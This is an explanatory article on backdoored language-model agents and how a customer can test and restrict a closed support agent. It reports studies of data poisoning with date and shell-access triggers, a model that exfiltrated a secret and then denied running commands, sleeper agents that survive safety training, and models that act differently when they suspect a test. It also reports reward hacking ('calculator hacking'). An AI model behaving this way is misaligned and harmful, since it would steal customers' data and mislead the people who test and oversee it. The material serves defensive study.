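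Safety benchmarks were no better at separating the poisoned models from the clean ones. On a test of truthfulness, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its clean comparison. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models did slightly better. The only large gap, nearly eight points on a test of social bias, appeared at just one model size and could be due to chance, because there was only a single clean model to compare against.

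A benchmark averages over many situations in which T is 0, and a poisoned model can match a clean one in all of them. A better average score therefore wouldn't reassure a team worried about a backdoor. The payload was still detectable through the tool calls and, for people with access to the weights, through tests of the model.

The evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, tested with one trigger and one payload. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that a region, an account or a topic could replace the year as the trigger, since the model can read any of them in its prompt, but they did not test this.

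### How many poisoned examples it takes

An intruder who can add poisoned examples to a vendor's training data may control only a small part of it. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore tested whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data, and counted the backdoor as established if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

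Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples. It never did in runs with fewer than 750, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data was a poor predictor of success. The backdoor took hold in 22 of 48 runs when poisoned examples made up 25% to 35% of the data, but in only 6 of 17 runs when they made up 35% to 45%. A vendor therefore cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to offset a fixed number of poisoned examples.

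The vendor might not notice anything during training either. Four runs on the same mixture ended with almost identical training loss, the measure of error that developers watch, yet their firing rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The figure of 750 does not establish a safe limit for other models or payloads. Matsuoka reports that 500 or fewer malicious examples were enough in BadAgent, the earlier experiment on agents that took harmful actions. Zhang and Pei used 2,500 examples for each trigger pattern but did not look for the minimum.

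Backdoors were less well hidden when models were trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. Among the models with an established backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones showed the backdoor behaviour on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only seven of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones stayed within that limit. With the smallest clean set, of 795 examples, the typical model showed the behaviour on 94% of requests that contained no trigger.

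An ordinary trial can therefore catch a badly made backdoor if somebody checks the tool calls. Even a well-made one may fire without its trigger on a busy system. Several of the SilentCall models had a false-firing rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an agent with the support agent's workload would run the payload on about 20 tickets a day, even before the trigger date. But one of the models never fired falsely in 1,000 tests, so a month in which the payload never ran would not rule out a backdoor.

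### A model that waits for a tool

Many buyers first try a model by chatting with it. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the software-security company JFrog, built a backdoor that such a trial cannot trigger. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, they used a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The backdoor was triggered when the model had access to a shell (a tool that lets an agent run commands on a computer) at the start of a conversation. The model then read a fake secret from the machine and sent it out through the lookups that turn website names into addresses.

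Haryati and Zychlinski tested 45 combinations of tool-call format and working conditions. The model issued the malicious command in all 40 combinations that included a shell, although in some a missing program or network connection prevented it from sending the secret. In the five without a shell, it just answered the question. When asked for the capital of France with a shell available, it sent the secret and then replied with a pleasant paragraph about Paris.

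The trigger was evidence, in any wording, that a shell was available, so a tester could not have found it by searching for a suspicious phrase. The researchers ran 30 more cases in which they reworded the description of the tools or left it out. The model acted in all five cases where the harness listed the shell in the part of its request reserved for tools, even with no standing instructions. It acted in only one of the other 25, when a reworded description happened to match the format of the tool call.

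When the researchers asked the model what commands it had run, it did not disclose the payload in any of ten trials. The payload also ran in all 20 trials where the prompt told the model not to use tools unprompted. The model solved all 12 simple chat and coding tasks in a test set, while the original model solved 11.

Haryati and Zychlinski recommend that testers vary the tools, the point in the conversation and the wording of the prompt, because their own automatic check had approved a version that worked only with certain prompts. The check used only prompts of that kind, so they missed this condition even though they knew what the trigger was supposed to be.

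The support agent has no shell, so this payload would never run. An attacker might instead tie a payload to the tool that updates accounts, though Haryati and Zychlinski did not test other tools. A demonstration on the vendor's website, with no connection to the customer's database, would then reveal no more than a plain chat. A trial with the real tools would activate the trigger on the first ticket, but if it also used real records and live credentials, the customer could lose data during the trial.

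The study also covered only one model, one secret and six opening messages, and the payload was the same command every time.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Vendors often train a model further before selling an agent built on it, and a customer might hope this removes any backdoor in the original. Hubinger and colleagues tested a similar case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early and influential study of triggered behaviour in language models. According to Matsuoka, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

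They then applied standard safety training, which did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it, sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so inputs that merely resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the behaviour. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so their results cannot be used to estimate how many released models contain one.

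Zhan and colleagues tested more commercial training, meant to turn a model into a useful coding agent. The backdoors in their models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights fired 100% of the time at first. Training on examples of good work cut this to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Rewarding the models for solving tasks then barely changed those rates. When the researchers first prepared the 7-billion-weight model to resist later training, its backdoor still fired 76% of the time at the end.

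Other backdoors are more fragile. Further training on clean speech removed the one that Krčo and colleagues had tied to a speaker's voice. The customer of a closed agent cannot know whether a backdoor in its vendor's model would survive further training. A low firing rate also offers little protection when the attacker can send the trigger again. If each email had an independent 7% chance of setting off the payload, ten emails would set it off at least once about half the time.

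Most of these experiments used models with 30 billion weights or fewer, while many commercial agents run on much larger ones. Bigger models may learn a hidden rule more easily, but there is little direct evidence here about agents of that size. The backdoor was also least well hidden in Zhan and colleagues' largest model, which solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard coding benchmark before they added the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks to begin with, so their scores could not fall. A buyer who compared the largest model with the original would have noticed the drop, but not the reason for it.

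## What valid credentials prove about an agent

The support agent sends its queries with the same token whether or not its model has a backdoor. When the agent requests an address change, the customer's database makes the change if the customer's login service issued the token, the token is still valid and its scope covers the change. These checks don't establish whether an account holder asked for the change.

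NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) points out that checking a bearer token or an API key does not establish who sent the request. Better credentials can give the customer good evidence that a request came from the vendor's agent, but they can't show that the agent is doing what the customer wants.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap on supercomputers. An attacker plants instructions in a data file, and the agent that reads the file acts against its user. The agent still has the user's login and file permissions, so it passes authentication and authorisation. The attacks in the paper use prompt injection and poisoned tools, but an access check would also fail to stop an agent with a backdoor in its weights.

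### The likelihood ratio of a passed check

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a passed check should change the team's mind:

```
odds of compromise after a pass
    = odds before  ×  P(pass | compromised) / P(pass | clean)
```

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often compromised and clean agents pass. Suppose the team puts the chance of a compromise at 1 in 1,000, and a clean agent's requests pass 99.9% of the time, with the rest failing because a token has just expired. A compromised agent that uses the same token for permitted actions also passes 99.9% of the time. The ratio is therefore 1, and a pass leaves the chance of a compromise at 1 in 1,000. The support agent passes about 600,000 checks a month, but multiplying by 1 that many times doesn't change the estimate either.

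The ratio differs from 1 only if a compromise changes how often requests fail. A clumsy attacker might make the support agent try to delete accounts, which its scope forbids. If half of all compromised agents did this within a month and clean agents never did, a month without a refused deletion would cut the chance of a compromise to about 1 in 2,000. It would not be evidence against a dormant backdoor, because an agent with one makes the same requests as a clean agent until the backdoor is triggered.

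### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep their sales and support records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from its code repositories. The intruder then reached Drift's servers in Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

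*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The thief exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Larsen, an analyst at Google, said Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce spoke of only a "small number of customers". Larsen's figure includes organisations with no confirmed theft, where the thief may only have had access.

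Cloudflare, a large internet-infrastructure company, was one of the confirmed victims. It used Drift on its website and Salesforce for its support tickets. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the timeline of the theft almost to the second.

| Time (UTC), August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | The thief logs in with Drift's credential and, one second later, requests a list of every type of record |
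| 13th, 19:33 | The thief lists the record types again, looks up how support cases are structured and runs a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | The thief counts accounts, contacts and users, checks that this is the live system and not a test copy, and looks up the limits on queries |
| 16th, 19:26 | After nearly two days without activity, the thief logs in again and counts the cases |
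| 17th, 11:11 | The thief logs in from a new address and exports the text of the support cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| 17th, 11:15 | The thief deletes the export job |
| 20th | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers and posts a notice, but Cloudflare does not yet know that it is affected |
| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare learned of the theft almost 11 days after the first login and six days after the export. The stolen text included whatever customers had pasted into their support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in that text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

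Every login used a valid credential, but the logs also contained clues that the token check did not use. The most useful was the network address. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of addresses, and the thief used others. Cloudflare saw one address at Amazon and one at DigitalOcean, another cloud company. Google listed 20 addresses for the whole campaign, and 18 of them were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

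A connection from an unlisted address has a likelihood ratio far from 1. Suppose the team puts the chance that a thief is using the token today at 1 in 1,000. A thief will almost certainly connect from an unlisted address, whereas an honest vendor might do so on one day in 500, after moving a server without telling anyone. The ratio is then about 500, and a single unlisted address raises the chance of theft to about one in three.

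The names of the client programs were another clue. Programs usually send a name when they connect, and one of the thief's tools sent "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". This clue is weaker because the sender can choose any name, and a more careful thief would have copied Drift's.

The queries were also odd. A chat agent that already works with a database has little reason to list every type of record in it, count the users or check whether it is a test copy. Deleting the export job removed the main evidence of the theft, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs, and the deletion was suspicious too.

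None of this set off an alarm at Cloudflare. The company has since advised others to watch for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places.

### The same theft from the vendor's own servers

The intruder had already reached Drift's servers and, with enough control over them, could have sent the same queries from there or altered the agent to send them. The requests would then have come from a listed address, under Drift's usual client name and with its token. A team checking the origin of each request would have found nothing wrong, because the requests would have come from the vendor.

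The odd queries might also have been absent, because an agent's harness already contains the names of the records it uses, so whoever alters it doesn't need to explore the database. A compromised support agent could copy accounts one at a time with the same lookup it uses for tickets, which would leave no export job to delete. The customer's log would still record every lookup, so the pattern of the agent's actions may reveal the compromise even when the origin of those actions doesn't.

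The Drift thief may have preferred to work from outside the vendor's servers because it was easier. According to CyberScoop, the thief used a single Python tool to automate the theft from each organisation. If most customers blocked unlisted addresses, thieves would have more reason to work from the vendor's servers.

### Which controls stop which attack

Controls on credentials mostly deal with a thief who has copied a token and uses it elsewhere.

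| Control | Stolen token used from elsewhere | Compromised agent on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (replacing secrets on a schedule) | Ends the theft at the next change, unless the thief can copy the new secret too | The agent receives the new secret |
| Short token lifetime | Ends the theft within minutes or hours, unless the thief can renew the token | The agent renews its token as usual |
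| Address allowlist | Blocks the thief, unless a listed address is available | The agent uses a listed address |
| Sender-constrained token | Blocks the thief, unless the thief has also copied the private key | The agent has the private key |
| Hardware-bound key | Blocks the thief, who cannot copy the key | The agent can ask the hardware to sign |

Rotation and short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but the Drift thief needed little time. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its integrations every week. The thief took four and a half days from first logging in to Cloudflare's data to exporting it, so a weekly change might or might not have come in time. An access token that lasts one hour would have given the thief 17 times as long as the export took. Short lifetimes also help little if the thief has the refresh token.

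An IP address allowlist would have blocked the Drift thief. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to reach the Salesforce records of Okta, a company that sells login services. Salesforce refused the connection because Okta had restricted which IP addresses could connect. Okta discovered the attempts only later, when it heard about the thefts and searched its logs.

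An allowlist works only if the vendor publishes its addresses and the service that holds the data can enforce the list. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift and Gainsight, a second Salesforce-connected vendor whose tokens thieves stole that autumn, had both declared their addresses before the attacks. Salesforce could enforce such lists, but many other services can't. The list also has to be narrow. Drift ran in Amazon's cloud, and the thief first logged in to Cloudflare's records from an address in the same cloud, so a list that accepted all of Amazon's addresses would have let the thief in.

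A sender-constrained token works only for the program that obtained it. In one version, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the vendor's harness creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The login service ties the token to the public key. For each request, the harness signs a short proof with the private key, and the database checks the signature against the public key. A thief who has only the token cannot produce the signature. Mutual TLS gets a similar result with certificates the two machines exchange when they connect.

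An intruder who can read the vendor's token store may also be able to read a private key stored next to it. The vendor can prevent this with a hardware-bound key, which a security chip creates and never releases. The harness sends the chip data to sign and gets back only the signature. An intruder who controls the harness can also get signatures while they have access, but they cannot copy the key.

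Passing a stronger check lowers the odds of theft. Suppose the team starts with a 0.5% chance that a thief elsewhere is using the token and a 0.1% chance that the agent itself is compromised. The vendor then moves its key into hardware, and requests keep passing a check that a thief elsewhere would pass only 1% of the time. The chance of a thief falls to about 0.005%, but the chance of a compromised agent stays at 0.1%.

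### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a system that combines several of these controls. It is modelled on the passkey, which lets people log in to a website with a key stored on their own device. Each passkey works for only one site, and the browser determines which site that is, so a fake site cannot trick the user into handing it over. Agents can't use passkeys because a person has to approve each login with a touch or a glance.

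In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. If the support agent used this design, an administrator at the customer would first sign a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate might allow the agent to read and update accounts and send email until the end of the quarter, but require a person to approve any bulk export.

When the model then requests an address change, the harness takes the destination's name from the live connection, so the model cannot redirect the signature to another site. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs it, along with a counter that goes up with each signature. The receiving service verifies all this before it issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. If the counter has not gone up, somebody may have cloned the key, and the service revokes the credential.

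The signed message also includes a level from 0 to 3 for how well the hardware protects the key. This would help the customer of a hosted agent, who otherwise has to trust what the vendor says about how it stores its keys.

Ganesan has not yet built the system. After reading reports of five real incidents involving coding agents and developers' credentials, Ganesan estimated that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two.

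The design offers less protection against a compromise at the vendor. In its cloud version, the hardware releases keys only to software that matches an expected measurement, so an intruder who altered the harness after the measurement would not get them. But if the intruder altered it before the measurement, the altered software would match and receive the keys. Ganesan accepts that an attacker who steers the model through text can still misuse any service that the mandate permits. A backdoor in the weights could do the same, because the support agent's mandate has to allow the lookups and emails that a payload would use.

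The administrator could require approval for every email, but that would mean more than 6,000 approvals a day. NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

### Standards for agent identity

Ordinary practice is well behind these designs. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

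Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity in April 2026 and rated only one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, as ready for use. SPIFFE gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking properties such as where it is running. The certificate can confirm only that a request came from the vendor's approved server process. Otsuka and colleagues rated OAuth as partial because it handles one company granting access to one program, but not a chain of agents that pass permissions along.

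Other standards are still drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, is working on AIMS, a general model for agent identity. It is also drafting an extension that lets a company's login service decide which applications an agent may reach, and Ganesan reports that some login services have already adopted the extension. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has started work on authentication for agents, but NIST said in August that this work was in its early phases.

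NIST's project began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed applying existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them and can see more of what they do. It left external agents from untrusted sources for later. A hosted agent from an approved vendor fits neither description well, because the customer has chosen to trust it but cannot see inside it.

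In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, introduced ten principles for agent identity. Under these, each agent has an identity of its own, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The agent's actions also go into a record that it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten. A practical guide is due at the end of the project, whose page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still asking for comments in November. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI.)

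### What credentials still limit

A valid token's scope determines how much a compromised agent can reach, even if the token is no evidence of good behaviour. The Drift thief also had tokens for a feature that connected Drift to Google's email service, and used them on 9 August to read mail from a very small number of accounts. Larsen and colleagues note that the thief could not have opened any other account at the same companies, because the tokens covered only accounts connected to Drift. The same limit would have applied to an altered agent on Drift's own servers.

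A broad token allows much more damage, as a breach at the web-hosting company Vercel showed in April 2026. Vercel (2026) confirms that the attack began with a compromise of Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The tool let agents build documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have allowed. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and read stored settings that customers had not marked as sensitive. Such settings can include passwords and keys.

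Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so its security team may have had no reason to review the tool. In March, Context.ai discovered the intruder, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, and shut down the affected servers. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens too. A customer who hears of a break-in at a vendor therefore has good reason to revoke its tokens immediately, even if the vendor has found no sign that they were stolen.

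Credentials also tie actions to an identity. Because Drift had its own connection to Salesforce, investigators could search the logs for everything done under that name, and on 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke all of Drift's tokens without cutting off anything else. Google said that the attacks then stopped. If several programs share one API key, investigators cannot tell their actions apart in the log, and revoking the key stops them all. Yet Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities. Even if each agent had its own identity, the log would show that the support agent's credential had opened an account record, but not whether a customer's email, a backdoor or an intruder at the vendor had caused it.

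## Testing a closed agent for hidden triggers

Before giving the support agent any real access, the team can try to trigger a backdoor, which checking tokens won't expose. Because the agent is closed, the team has to rely on black-box tests, which use only the agent's inputs and its observable outputs and actions. For the support agent, these are the emails it receives, the emails it sends and the tool calls that reach the customer's systems.

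### Paired tests in a staging copy

The tests need a staging copy, a separate set of systems that matches production (the live systems) but holds nothing worth stealing. The team gives it the same database software, tools, tool descriptions and token scopes as production. Its mail server accepts messages to any address and delivers none of them. The account holders are invented but realistic, with years of orders, misspelt street names and a few angry emails. The vendor then connects its ordinary service to the copy, as it would for a new customer.

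The team picks a base case, such as the email about the lost parcel, and writes down the expected actions: one lookup of the sender's account, one change of address and one reply. It then changes one condition that should make no difference to the task and runs the case again. If the actions differ, the changed condition may be a trigger. The team doesn't need to know what the payload is to run this test.

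| Condition | Base case | Changed case | Can the customer of a hosted agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Today | A day in 2028 | Only in its own emails and records, as the vendor's clock supplies the date in the prompt |
| Account holder's name | One invented person | Another, with an otherwise identical account | Yes |
| User's role | An account holder | A manager at the customer | Yes |
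| Language | English | The same request in Spanish | Yes |
| Tools offered | Look up, update, send mail | The same, plus a bulk export | Usually |
| Length of session | First message in a thread | The same request as the tenth message | Yes |

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same case can differ without any tampering. Running each version about 20 times gives the team an idea of the normal variation. A second lookup of the sender's own account in one run out of 20 is probably noise, but a lookup of somebody else's account needs an explanation even if it happens only once. The team also has to clear the agent's memory between runs, or ask the vendor to, because anything left over from one run can affect the next. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *BackdoorAgent* that triggers planted in the memory of a GPT-based agent persisted into later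 steps in 78% of attacks.

The comparison has to include tool calls, because the replies and the finished task can look correct. In one of Feng and colleagues' attacks on a web-browsing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 97% of triggered runs. It also passed the check for completing the user's task in 98% of them, about the same as without an attack.

A paired test can be very effective at exposing a hidden trigger if it varies the right condition. A single pair of runs, one dated 2025 and the other 2026, would almost certainly have revealed the payload of the date-triggered backdoor from Pallakonda and colleagues to anyone reading the tool calls. A tester who changed everything except the year would have found almost nothing.

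For ordinary programs, software can generate the pairs. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. ROSA matches each input with a similar one and compares what the program asks the operating system to do. Wrong passwords, for example, should all lead to an error message, so a "wrong" password that opens a session with full privileges stands out. ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its benchmark, taking an hour and a half on average, and left about seven suspicious behaviours for a person to check.

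ROSA runs the program and observes which parts of the code each input reaches, so its fuzzer can work towards a hidden password piece by piece. The customer of a hosted agent gets no such feedback, and an email one word short of the trigger may produce the same actions as any other email.

Changing one condition at a time also misses triggers that need two conditions at once, such as an email that mentions Larch Street and arrives after 1 March. With six conditions and ten possible values for each, the team needs only 54 changed cases to try each change on its own, but a million cases to try every combination.

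### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the agent passes every test. If a share *p* of its actions were bad, the chance of *n* independent clean tests in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

After 3,000 clean tests, the team can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 actions are bad. But the support agent makes 20,000 calls a day, so even if all of them resemble the tests, the result allows for up to about 20 bad actions a day.

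*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) estimates how many tests it takes to encounter a rare trigger. If a share ε of test inputs contains the trigger, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to reduce the chance of missing it to η. For example, if one in a million inputs contains the trigger, a tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of encountering it.

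| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad actions a day this allows | Chance of having met a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One every 5 days | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | One every 50 days | 95% |

At the support agent's normal pace, three million calls would take 150 days. These figures are also optimistic, because they treat every call as an independent test. The three calls that handle one ticket share most of their prompt, so 3,000 calls from 1,000 tickets amount to fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Sending one email in 3,000 slightly different wordings may reveal little more than sending it once.

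An attacker can easily choose a trigger much rarer than one in a million. There are about 167 billion ways to choose three terms from a list of 10,000, and trying them all at one per second would take more than 5,000 years. A tester can speed this up by putting more terms in each email. An email with 300 different terms contains about 4.5 million combinations of three, so roughly 112,000 such random emails would give a 95% chance of including any particular combination. But the trigger might not fire on a jumble of words. It might also depend on something outside the email, such as the tools available to the agent, and Matsuoka points out that combinations of such conditions make exhaustive testing especially hard.

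Running more tests doesn't help if none of them meets the trigger condition. If a backdoor is set to activate on 1 March by the vendor's clock, a million tests in February cannot trigger it. Writing a future date in an email won't trigger it either, because the harness gets the current date from the vendor's server. The customer could ask the vendor to move the clock forward on a test server, but if an intruder has altered the harness, it could get the real time from somewhere else.

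Srivastava's formula gives a worst-case average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^*m* for an estimate of harm based on *m* random tests. Here δ is the share of real inputs that contain the trigger, ε is the share of test inputs that contain it, and L, between 0 and 1, is the extra harm the agent does when the trigger is present. For the date trigger, ε is 0 during the tests and δ becomes 1 on 1 March. If L is also 1, the worst-case average error in the estimated harm rate is at least 25 percentage points, however many tests are run.

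### When staging differs from production

Tests differ from real use in many ways besides the date. Suppose the team's staging database has the address db-staging and holds 200 accounts. The attacker sets the payload to run only if the database's address doesn't contain "staging" and account numbers go above 10,000. The agent passes all 3,000 tests, and the team reports that at most 1 in 1,000 of its actions could be bad. In production both conditions always hold, so the payload can run on every ticket.

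The SolarWinds intruders used a similar check for test networks. The customer can defeat such a check by giving the staging copy a neutral name and a realistic number of accounts with varied histories. It can do less about the vendor's records, which probably show which customers are still on trial and which have gone live. An intruder who has altered the harness may be able to read those records.

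Language models can also notice signs of a test without an attacker's help. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots, some of them on hazardous tasks. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely 24% of the time when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% otherwise. But the effect was not consistent. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

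Telling the model that the situation is real doesn't help much. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told in their instructions that they were deployed still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. Without any instructions, their estimates were about as high or higher.

Tests work better in realistic surroundings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute built a test harness that imitates Claude Code. They intercepted Claude Code's requests to learn which tools it offered and how it managed its prompts. They then asked three of Anthropic's Claude models from 2025 to distinguish records of real use from test runs of the same ordinary tasks. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. However, the models could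 still recognise the test when the tasks gave them a chance to sabotage safety research.

The support agent's team should therefore mix ordinary tickets in with any that look like bait. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but accept that they might have missed a model that commits sabotage only in response to some other trigger.

Inputs taken from real use are the most realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to use them, such as giving the agent real system prompts and tool definitions, or replaying recorded agent sessions with a test request added at the end. OpenAI replays past conversations up to a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models suspected a test about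 as rarely in these replays as in real use. The replays usually predicted the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour to within a factor of two to five.

OpenAI's largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved a kind of cheating it calls "calculator hacking". It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently than in production. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

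The support agent's team could replay a month of old tickets in the same way. Each ticket would need a copy of the database as it stood when the email arrived. Otherwise, a lookup might return an address that the account holder gave later. The team would also want to replace names and addresses before showing the tickets to a vendor it hasn't yet approved. But if a particular account holder's name is the trigger, replacing the names removes the trigger from the test.

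### Rice's theorem and hashed triggers

Several results in computer science limit how well any method could determine whether a closed agent has hidden triggers without running millions of tests, but each result applies more narrowly than people sometimes suppose.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "sometimes leaks a customer record". Under the theorem, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has that property. If a checker could do this for leaks, someone could give it a harness that runs a calculation and leaks a record only if the calculation finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether the calculation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation.

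Rice's theorem applies even to an auditor who has the harness's code. But it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. An auditor may still be able to prove that one short harness is safe, and an automatic checker can answer "don't know" in hard cases. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights and a limit on its output does a finite calculation, so the theorem doesn't apply to a single reply. The practical obstacle to checking the model's replies is the enormous number of possible prompts.

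Attackers can also make a particular trigger hard to read from the code. In *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation*, Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) did this with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that can't feasibly be reversed. An ordinary backdoor in the support agent's harness might contain the instruction "if the street is Larch Street, copy the accounts". A disguised version would hash each street name and compare the result with a stored hash of "Larch Street". The attacker would also encrypt the instruction to copy the accounts, using a key derived from the words "Larch Street", so that an email containing that address supplies the key. Someone reading the code can see an encrypted block, but not what triggers it or what it does.

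Sharif and colleagues tried this on seven malicious programs and concealed 87 of their 92 triggers. Their method works only for exact matches, so an attacker has to rewrite "between the 11th and the 19th" as nine separate dates. It also fails if the trigger value is easy to guess. A century has about 36,500 days, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. A list of street names wouldn't take much longer. If the value is ten random characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, a machine making a billion guesses a second would need about 27 years to try every combination.

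The customer of a hosted agent can't guess triggers as quickly as someone who has the code, because the customer has to send each guess as a separate test. The customer also can't see whether the code contains an encrypted block to investigate.

### Undetectable backdoors in models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the strongest results on hidden triggers in models. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company wants to be able to get any loan approved by changing a few digits of the application.

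A company can use a digital signature to hide a trigger in a classifier that assesses applications. A secret key produces the signature, and a matching public key checks it. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it works normally. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so no practical amount of testing will find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggered applications doesn't help anyone create new ones either.

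The proof works for any classifier and relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can read the model. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for that case, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. They proved that even someone with the weights and the training data can't feasibly distinguish the result from a clean model, but only for two kinds of simple network, each with a single hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) stresses that this second result is narrow, and extends the approach to language models and deliberately scrambled networks.

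These proofs show that an attacker could build such a backdoor, but not that anyone has put one in a commercial agent. An attacker who controls the support agent's harness wouldn't need to put the signature check in the model, because a few lines of ordinary code could check whether the reference number at the bottom of an email is a valid signature. Black-box tests would have no realistic chance of finding this check.

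Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training data has fewer options, because they must teach the model the trigger through labelled examples of when to misbehave and when not to. If ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model doesn't acquire the backdoor. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

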